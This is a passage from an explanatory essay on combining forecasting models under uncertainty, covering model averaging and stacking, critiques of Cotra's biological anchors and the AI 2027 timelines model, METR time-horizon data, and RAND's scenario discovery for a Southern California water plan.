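Of the 5.75% average, 5 percentage points, or 87%, come from the high-risk model, which fits the data less well. Doubling the low-risk model's estimate would raise the average only to 6.5%, while doubling the high-risk model's would raise it to 10.75%. To bring the average down to 2%, the data would have to favour the low-risk model by 18 to 1. Examining the high-risk model is therefore more useful for judging whether the risk is serious than refining the low-risk model.

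The marginal likelihood can be a misleading guide to how well a model predicts. It averages the model's fit over all the parameter values allowed at the start, so a model scores lower if many of those values fit the data poorly. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1. An analyst who starts with a very wide prior, with a scale of 10, could just as well have chosen a scale of 100. The fitted model would make practically the same predictions, but its posterior probability would fall by roughly a factor of ten.

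In the example above, making this change to the high-risk model would turn the 3 to 1 ratio into 30 to 1 and lower the average to 1.6%. Making it to the low-risk model instead would raise the average to 15.6%, and in both cases each model's own forecast would stay the same.

### Stacking, for when no model is true

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, which makes full sense only if one of the models is true. Statisticians call this the M-closed case. In the M-open case, the true process is not among the models and nobody can write it down. The weights still add up to 100%, and as data accumulate, nearly all of the weight goes to whichever model is closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better.

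For example, suppose 24 of the 60 recorded years in the town with the reservoir were dry. One model gives each year a 20% chance of being dry, and the other gives it 70%. The records are about 190 times as probable under the first model, so with equal priors it gets 99.5% of the weight, and the combined forecast is just over 20%. But 40% of the years were dry, and putting 60% of the weight on the first model and 40% on the second would have matched that exactly.

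Stacking would find that mixture, because it sets the weights by how well the combination predicts. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability it gives to the missing one. After repeating this for all n observations, the analyst chooses the weights wₖ that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ),

where yᵢ is the observation left out and y₋ᵢ is all the others. The weights cannot be negative and have to add up to one. Yao and colleagues recommend this over Bayesian model averaging when no candidate is true, on the basis of simulations and real data. Where possible, though, they would rather build one larger model that contains the others as special cases, as the town could do by adding a drift parameter.

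The theory behind stacking is less secure in the M-open case, where nobody can specify the true model. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, with enough data, stacking gives the best combination when a true model exists outside the list and an analyst could in principle specify it. The proof does not extend to the M-open case, although other statisticians have used stacking there with good results. The probability a mixture gives an event also cannot fall outside the range its component models give. If both of the town's models had put the chance of a dry year below 30%, no set of weights would have produced 40%. Stacking also requires outcomes to score the models against, and analysts of AI catastrophe, unlike the town, have none.

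### Models that share their mistakes

Neither kind of weighting makes the models independent. If an analyst adds a near-copy of the low-risk model to the earlier pair and gives all three equal priors, the weights become 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the average falls from 5.75% to 3.7% without any new evidence. Stacking avoids this particular problem because a copy makes no new mixtures possible.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. If n models have equally large errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the error in their simple average is

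σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second part shrinks toward zero, leaving ρ. Averaging twenty models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance less than averaging two independent ones. Averaging removes only the errors on which the models differ, so it cannot remove the shared flaws that Kalra and colleagues see in climate models. Stacking cannot detect an error that every model makes in the same direction and that has not yet affected the observations.

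### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy applied model averaging to AI in a draft report that became perhaps the most influential forecast of its time. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra assumed that computing power was the main obstacle, and estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when a developer could pay for them.

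For the first part, Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Because what counts as "training" a brain is not obvious, Cotra considered six hypotheses, called anchors. The estimates below are from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

| Anchor | What the training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
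| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same as short horizon, but with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, but with feedback that can take up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

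Two of the weights are uncertain because published summaries disagree. Epoch AI gives 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, while *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the reverse. The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. This is a limited version of Ord and colleagues' term for a failed argument, since it covers only underestimates.

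Cotra averaged the probabilities that the anchors implied for each year, not the amounts of computation. The average amount would have been about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, nearly all of it due to evolution. In symbols,

P(affordable by year t) = Σ wₖ × P(FLOP needed under anchor k ≤ FLOP affordable in year t).

For the second part, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

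The forecast seemed robust. When Astral Codex Ten changed the weights and several other inputs together, the median moved only to about 2065, though some of the changes pushed it in opposite directions. Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The essay raised the question of whether this was because the true date was in that range or because something was wrong.

A simpler explanation for the anchors' agreement is that when affordable computation grows exponentially, a huge difference in computing requirements becomes a modest difference in dates. All six anchors also used essentially the same forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms, so their agreement is not evidence that those forecasts were right.

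### What went wrong with the forecast

The mistake was in an assumption that all the anchors shared, the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from early 2026, compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later figures. "Effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had been growing 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but algorithms had become about three times as efficient every year, rather than the 1.3 times she had forecast.

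The forecast of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because progress on a harder and vaguer goal seemed likely to take longer. Later research found that the apparent rate can vary tenfold with the task and is faster on hard tasks, where there is more room for improvement. Cotra had acknowledged that the forecast of algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least attention.

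The table uses simple division to show how much this matters. It starts from the computation used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, which was about 10²³ FLOP, and assumes constant growth in effective computation. Its dates are earlier than those in Cotra's report because it leaves out the slowdown in the report's spending forecast.

| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
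|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |

Any weighting of these three anchors gives a date of 2036 or later at the slower growth rate and 2034 or earlier at the faster one. The growth rate, which is the same for every anchor, therefore matters more than the weights, although much of the debate over the report was about the weights. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the full model's estimate.

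The revisions to the forecast mostly changed its structure. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. One main reason was that AI might not need to do nearly all scientific work to be transformative, because automating AI research would speed up everything else. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop of this kind to the model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

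By late 2026 AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The forecast's median, in the 2050s, now looks much too late. Events have not strictly refuted the forecast, since it gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. Its basic idea has held up better than its date, because progress has followed computing power closely. According to Astral Codex Ten, there was no sign as of early 2026 of the complete change of method that Yudkowsky had expected to make such calculations irrelevant.

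The omissions that Cotra's supporters had worried about could have made her forecast too early or too late. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Holden Karnofsky warned that computing power might not be the real bottleneck. Researchers might find no practical way to give a model millions of attempts at a hard task, in which case the forecast would be too early. But he thought it more likely to be too late, because someone might find a much more efficient method, or because useful AI would bring in money and help that sped up the work.

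### Whether data could have set the weights

In 2020 there was almost no evidence for a formal weighting method to use. Five of the six anchors implied that transformative AI was far out of reach, and it was. Under each of these five, the probability of seeing no transformative AI by then was close to 100%, so their marginal likelihoods were nearly equal and a formal method would have left their weights where Cotra's judgement had put them.

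Cotra did count evidence against one of the anchors, the lifetime anchor. In its raw form, it gave a substantial chance that the amount of computation used for AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, would be enough for transformative AI, which had clearly not happened. Stacking could not have helped, because it needs repeated outcomes and transformative AI can arrive at most once.

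Even the arrival date of transformative AI will provide only limited evidence about the weights. If a rival model had given a 50% chance of arrival before 2030, arrival by then would favour the rival over Cotra's forecast by about 6 to 1, while non-arrival would favour Cotra's by a little under 2 to 1. Both results compare whole forecasts, so they cannot show whether the anchors or the growth rates made a forecast more or less accurate.

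Spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, however, yield new data every year and on many tasks, so an analyst could have fitted several models of each growth rate, scored them on years left out of the fitting, and combined them by stacking. This would still have required measuring algorithmic progress on frontier systems, which hardly anyone had done in 2020.

An easier improvement was also possible. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for using single values for price and algorithmic trends instead of ranges that change over time. Wider ranges would have raised the probability of early dates, and a sensitivity analysis might have shown that the estimate of algorithmic progress most needed checking.

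Estimates of catastrophe can't rely on these yearly figures. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, finds little empirical evidence behind such estimates and notes that experts often give their best guesses instead. Pooling the guesses does not make up for the missing evidence. In the 2026 survey of 241 language models, if the errors of any two models had a correlation of only 0.1, a simple average of all the answers would carry as much information as fewer than ten independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, it would carry as much as about two. Nobody can measure the true correlation.

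## The choice of growth curve in the AI 2027 forecast

Cotra's forecast missed mainly because it assumed too low a rate of algorithmic progress. AI 2027, a later and more widely read forecast, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a statistical model of when AI could take over coding at the leading AI company. The model's estimate depended heavily on whether progress followed an exponential curve, which has a constant growth rate, or a faster one, and the data from 2025 fitted both.

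### The time horizon

The model extends a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

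METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and tested AI models on the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that took those people that long. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

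The AI 2027 forecasters estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. They extrapolated from the 80% horizon, which they put at 15 minutes in early 2025. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Their central guess was that the next doubling would take 4.5 months. In 45% of the simulations, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In another 10%, growth was slower than exponential, and in the remaining 45% the doubling time stayed constant. This is model averaging with weights set by judgement. The model then assumed that research would speed up as AI improved, and added some months for the coder to become cheap and fast.

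### Constant and shrinking doubling times

If each doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 60 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total for n doublings is

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Ten doublings then take about 39 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total never exceeds 60, so infinitely many doublings are complete by month 60. In general, with a first doubling time T and a reduction α, the horizon becomes infinite at time T/α. Before then it is

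H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α),

H₀ is the starting horizon, and k is about 6.6 for a 10% reduction. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes under each assumption.

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 24 | 16 | 29 |
| 36 | 64 | 415 |
| 48 | 256 | about 40,000 |
| 60 | 1,024 | infinite |

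The curves differ by less than 10% after one year, which is well within the error of any measurement of time horizons, but by a factor of more than 150 after four years.

The curve also determines how much the other inputs matter. Going from 15 minutes of working time to Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder, 1.5 months, takes about 10 doublings, and going to Lifland's threshold of 10 years takes about 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the thresholds are 45 and 73 months away. If each doubling takes less time than the last, they are 29 and 37 months away, so the 80-fold disagreement shifts the date by eight months instead of 28.

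### The case for the faster curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, examined the model's text and code. The 10% reduction was one of the model's most influential inputs, yet it was the same in every simulation and no explanation was given for choosing 10%.

One of several reasons the forecasters gave for expecting faster-than-exponential growth was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this counts against such growth. If older models sat unreleased for longer, the gaps between models are wider than their release dates suggest, so recent progress is slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was the fast progress of 2024 and 2025, but that could equally be a one-off gain or a move to a faster exponential.

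The forecasters also suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because longer projects need few extra skills. Each gap is roughly six doublings, so if each doubling is 10% easier than the last, the second gap is about half as hard as the first (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), which is consistent with their suggestion. But titotal doubted their premise, because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

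The formula T/α does not include the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median of 2035 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, with mid-2026 as the most likely date.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI must be on a much slower part of the curve. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the doubling time at 15 minutes is 4.5 months, the first of those doublings would take 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years. With the same correction, starting at 7.5 minutes instead of 15 delays every date by only five months. This answers the objection to the curve, though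 the published code let users change the starting horizon without changing the first doubling time.

### Different curves through the same points

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data. One had shrinking doubling times, with a reduction of 8.4%, and the other accelerated more gently. Each had three adjustable parameters, and both fitted almost equally well. By 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. There were only 11 data points, while the full AI 2027 model had at least nine parameters.

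A further comparison used six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. titotal endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
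| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Depending on the curve, Jurkovic's threshold is reached as early as mid-2026 or never. Wider ranges for the doubling time would not have produced the last row, because growth with a constant or shrinking doubling time has no ceiling. The forecasters wrote that they agreed with this part of the critique and that it would have fit on their own blog.

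### Errors in the code and the revised dates

Some of the faults titotal found were mismatches between the forecasters' text and their code. According to a graph on the AI 2027 website, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and the plotted curve did not come from the model. The forecasters apologised for the graph and later found a bug in it. Their preferred version of the model started from the date when AI would match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks. According to the text, this date came from a fitted curve, but the code used dates that each forecaster had supplied. The forecasters replied that they had adjusted the fitted result by judgement and should have made this clearer.

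The most consequential error concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's central estimates were that AI made progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once there was a superhuman coder. The code joined these two values with a curve that passed through 3.1 at the halfway point. When titotal extended the curve back to 2022, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant to apply the curve only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.9 at the halfway point and never less than 1. This correction changed only the shape of the curve between the two endpoints, and by itself it delayed the median date by nine months.

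Lifland's median for the time horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 once the forecasters also made the other corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few improvements of their own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the faster curve and says it should have had more than 45% of the weight. Its main argument, which METR's researchers had also made, is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no length at which it starts to fail. No exponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The response adds that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another, so progress on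 long tasks should come in larger jumps.

titotal had objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a human forever. The two sides were partly using different definitions. The forecasters measure an AI against humans, so an infinite horizon requires it only to match them at any length, not to solve problems of unlimited difficulty. On that definition their argument is sound if such an AI ever exists, but it leaves open when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay almost exponential until horizons reach months or years, as the forecasters admit, though they think a gradual change likelier. Lifland also estimated how hard the doublings are at different lengths before working out what reduction this implied. The answer was about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. A fixed 10% is therefore too aggressive for short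 tasks compared with long ones, even by the estimates of the person who chose it.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal objected most to people making life decisions on the basis of such a model, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answered that people cannot avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays the cost now and collects the benefit over decades. Ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will arrive late, and refusing any long commitment amounts to assuming that it may arrive soon. In their view a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, much as armies learn from war games about Taiwan that cannot predict a real war. They also agreed with the advice about robust plans, but said that such plans have to work if AI arrives early too.

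This is a good defence of publishing the model, since other people found its errors only because the forecasters had released the code, but a weaker defence of relying on the median. A prospective law student benefits from knowing that dates from 2027 to the late 2030s are all compatible with the record. The median adds little to this, since changing one interpolation moves it by nine months. In some areas, it is also hard to find a plan that works well whenever automated AI research arrives. A government that expects it within two years would write emergency rules with the staff it has, while one that expects it in thirty would train specialists first, and doing half of each may work poorly in both cases.

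### The successor model

The group's next model, the AI Futures Model, still assumes that each doubling takes less than the one before, with a central reduction of 8% instead of 10%. It measures the doublings in effective computation instead of time, so the calendar dates also depend on how fast that computation grows. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters, listed in METR's *Notes*. His version predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032.

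In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

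Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get this date. One was to keep the old model and discard every simulation that did not match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This changes the model's parameters but not its structure, and it relies on a small and unusual set of runs. Simple extrapolations that left out further acceleration from automation gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods draw on evidence about the same company, so the similar dates are less reassuring than they look. Lifland and colleagues also looked into why so few of their simulations had matched METR's estimate. They considered both wrong parameters and wrong structure, and reached no firm conclusion.

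AI 2027's errors had made its dates too early, while the main departure from its successor's forecast was that AI sped up research sooner than expected. A forecaster who had added a year or two to every model's dates after the 2025 corrections would have been further off in 2026.

### What the newest time horizons show

*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's revised measurements from early 2026 gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, half the original seven months. The revision is strong evidence that recent growth is faster than the long-run rate, but it does not show whether the doubling time is still falling.

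*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out roughly ten months after o3. If the horizon had grown from o3's 110 minutes by doubling every seven months, it would have reached 4.9 hours by then. Doubling every 4.5 months would have given 8.6 hours, and AI 2027's curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, would have given 9.6 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was so wide because the model had solved nearly all of METR's tasks, few of which were long. The interval just excludes the seven-month curve but includes both faster curves, which differ by only an hour. The comparison is rough, since METR changed its measurements between the two models and AI 2027 used the 80% horizon.

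Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of four measures, including METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale represents exponential growth, so this result suggests a single step up to a faster exponential. Epoch AI dates the step in time horizons to October 2024 and estimates its size at 40%. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

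nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in late 2026 that each company had taken this step once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, possibly both because of large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. On this account the second acceleration was Anthropic catching up, and progress at the frontier did not double twice. Tests like Epoch AI's cannot rule out the shrinking-doubling curve, however, because over a year or two it stays close to an exponential.

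METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful.

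The gap appears to be larger in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts the best models' general capability scores into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate from its own internal work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

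These figures are evidence against the forecasts at both ends of titotal's table. The horizon had not reached 1.5 months on any measure by mid-2026, and 26.7 hours is already above the 10-hour ceiling in the last row. But someone who thinks the internal figures are the right ones could still believe in a ceiling. People now disagree partly about which quantity the curve should describe, and a better fit to METR's benchmark cannot resolve that.

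### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, a different measure, shows a much sharper change. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. At those rates, loss falls more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

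Standard scaling laws suggested a slowdown instead. In a common form, loss depends on the computation C used in training:

L = E + A × C^(−b),

where E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and A and b are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the part above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. The break does not refute this law, which describes what happens when a developer scales up one method of training. But it does show that extending either the old line or the law at a steady growth in computation would have given a poor forecast of OpenAI's loss in 2026.

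One possible cause of the break is AI that speeds up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary cause. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, with far more computing power than in its last successful attempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that account. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the break might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

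Even a real break in loss does not necessarily mean a break in AI capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises that loss covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Loss therefore did not capture most of the acceleration that came with reasoning models. In 2026, by contrast, there was a break in loss but none in two broad indices of capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

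The break is therefore good evidence against assuming that one constant rate will continue, but only weak evidence for AI 2027's particular curve. It rests on less than a year of data from one company, and there is no established formula for converting loss into time horizons. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once the delayed improvements are used up, whereas if AI progress is speeding up further AI research, the loss should fall faster and faster. Cotra and Denain's second line is straight, so its slope alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

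## Scenario discovery in a Southern California water plan

titotal responded to such different growth curves for AI by recommending plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. In 2006 a water agency east of Los Angeles began testing its long-term plan with that aim, helped by RAND and funded by the US National Science Foundation. *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire* (Knopman, Lempert and colleagues, 2008) describes the main study. RAND also surveyed the people who saw the results, so the case offers some evidence on how RDM works and how users respond to it.

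### The agency and its 2005 plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency served about 800,000 people in San Bernardino County and thought it might have to serve another 300,000 by 2025. According to *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008), 56% of its water was groundwater, 32% was imported and 1% was recycled. Its 2005 plan was to raise groundwater use by 75% by 2025 and to reuse about 70,000 acre-feet (86 million cubic metres) of treated wastewater a year, more than six times as much as before. Much of the recycled water would refill the groundwater basin, so missing the recycling target would also endanger the groundwater target.

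The agency was confident that the plan would work in the climate of the past few decades but, as RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) explains, had not yet considered a different climate. Projections from 21 climate models showed summers warming by 0.1 to 2°C by 2030. Winter rain and snow could increase by about 10% or decrease by up to 20%, with a decrease more likely. Less rain means less water soaking into the basin, while heat raises demand and shrinks the mountain snow that feeds the imports. The plan would produce a surplus at one end of this range and shortages at the other, so a forecast based on any single point in the range would have been a poor guide.

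Climate scientists working with RAND responded by averaging the 21 models, weighting each by how well it reproduced past climate and how closely it agreed with the others. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Raucher and Raucher, 2015), a set of case studies for water utilities, reports that with those weights the plan had a 7% chance of a shortage if the agency met its targets. The agency's decision-makers rejected this approach early on because they did not believe the probabilities. They had some reason for doubt, since a rule that rewards agreement gives extra weight to models that share a mistake.

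RAND's team also wrote four conventional scenarios, combining two climates with success or failure in meeting the plan's targets. In the slightly warmer and wetter climate, the agency had no shortages either way. In the hotter and drier one, it had shortages in 19% of years if it met its targets and in 42% if it missed them. These results clearly favored meeting the targets, but the team had chosen the four combinations by hand, and another might have been worse.

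### Framing the decision

RDM grew out of arguments at RAND about combat simulations. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* divides it into five steps:

1. Decision framing: agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties.
2. Evaluating strategies across futures: run each strategy through a simulation many times.
3. Vulnerability analysis: find the conditions in which a strategy fails.
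4. Trade-off analysis: compare what the strategies cost and which failures they prevent.
5. New futures and strategies: improve the options and repeat.

To frame the problem, analysts sort its parts into a table called XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the planners' control, L for the levers they can pull, R for the relationships that connect actions to results, and M for the measures of performance. The table for the Inland Empire is below.

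| Part | Inland Empire case |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Temperature and rainfall; how far climate change cuts imports; how much rain soaks into the groundwater basin; how much water new housing uses; costs of imports and of efficiency programmes; whether recycling and groundwater replenishment reach their targets |
| L: levers | Recycle more water sooner; put more recycled water into the basin; capture more storm water; use water more efficiently; expand a dry-year supply programme with the Metropolitan Water District, the regional wholesaler |
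| R: relationships | A simulation of the region's water supply and demand |
| M: measures | Cost of supplying water and cost of shortages, from 2005 to 2040 |

Recycling appears twice in the table because the agency could decide to recycle more but could not be sure of succeeding. To make the table, planners have to separate the decision from the outcome, which a plan full of targets tends to conflate.

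The simulation used WEAP (Water Evaluation and Planning), a tool from the Stockholm Environment Institute that tracks where water comes from, where it goes and how much remains. It needed more detailed local weather data than global climate models provide. *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management* (Groves, Yates and Tebaldi, 2008) presents a way to generate such data. For the Inland Empire, the method resampled the area's historical weather records to build hundreds of sequences whose trends matched those in the climate models. Day-to-day and month-to-month variation still matched the past, so the futures differed much more in their trends than in how the weather varied around them.

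RAND's team then ran the plan through 200 futures, each with its own combination of the uncertain inputs. All 200 had declining rainfall, because earlier runs had shown that the plan worked well in a wetter climate. For each future, the model added up the costs to 2040, giving less weight to later costs. In one of the bad futures, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages cost $1.9 billion, a total of $5.3 billion.

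The team counted any total cost above $3.75 billion as a failure. This was about 20% more than the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held, which implies an expected cost of about $3.1 billion. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

### The Patient Rule Induction Method

The analysts used scenario discovery to find out what those failures had in common. The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few of the inputs. With two inputs, the box is a rectangle on a chart.

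In an invented example, an analyst has 100 runs spread evenly over two inputs, a fall in rainfall of 0–20% and a cut in imports of 0–40%. The analyst marks 50 runs as failures and the rest as successes. PRIM starts with all 100 runs in the box and compares four slices of ten runs each, one from either end of each input's range. The slice with the smallest falls in rainfall contains no failures, and the slice with the largest falls contains nine. The slice with the smallest import cuts contains one failure, and the slice with the largest cuts contains ten. PRIM removes the slice with the smallest falls in rainfall because that leaves 50 failures among 90 runs, a higher share than removing any other slice would leave.

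It then compares four new slices from the edges of the smaller box, removes one, and continues. (Real applications usually remove a fixed percentage of the remaining runs.) The method is called "patient" because the slices are thin, so one bad cut can't discard much of the data.

Two measures show how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

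A box has high coverage if it contains most of the cases in which the plan fails, and high density if most of the cases it contains are failures. When density is high, the box's conditions reliably predict failure. Peeling raises density but lowers coverage.

| Runs left in the box | Failures left | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 90 | 50 | 100% | 56% |
| 80 | 49 | 98% | 61% |
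| 60 | 46 | 92% | 77% |
| 40 | 36 | 72% | 90% |
| 20 | 19 | 38% | 95% |

Shrinking the box from 40 runs to 20 raises density by five percentage points but lowers coverage by 34, so an analyst would probably stop at 40. The box might then be "rainfall falls by more than 7% and imports by more than 15%". Fourteen failures lie outside it, and the analyst can apply PRIM to the other 60 runs in case those failures have a common cause of their own.

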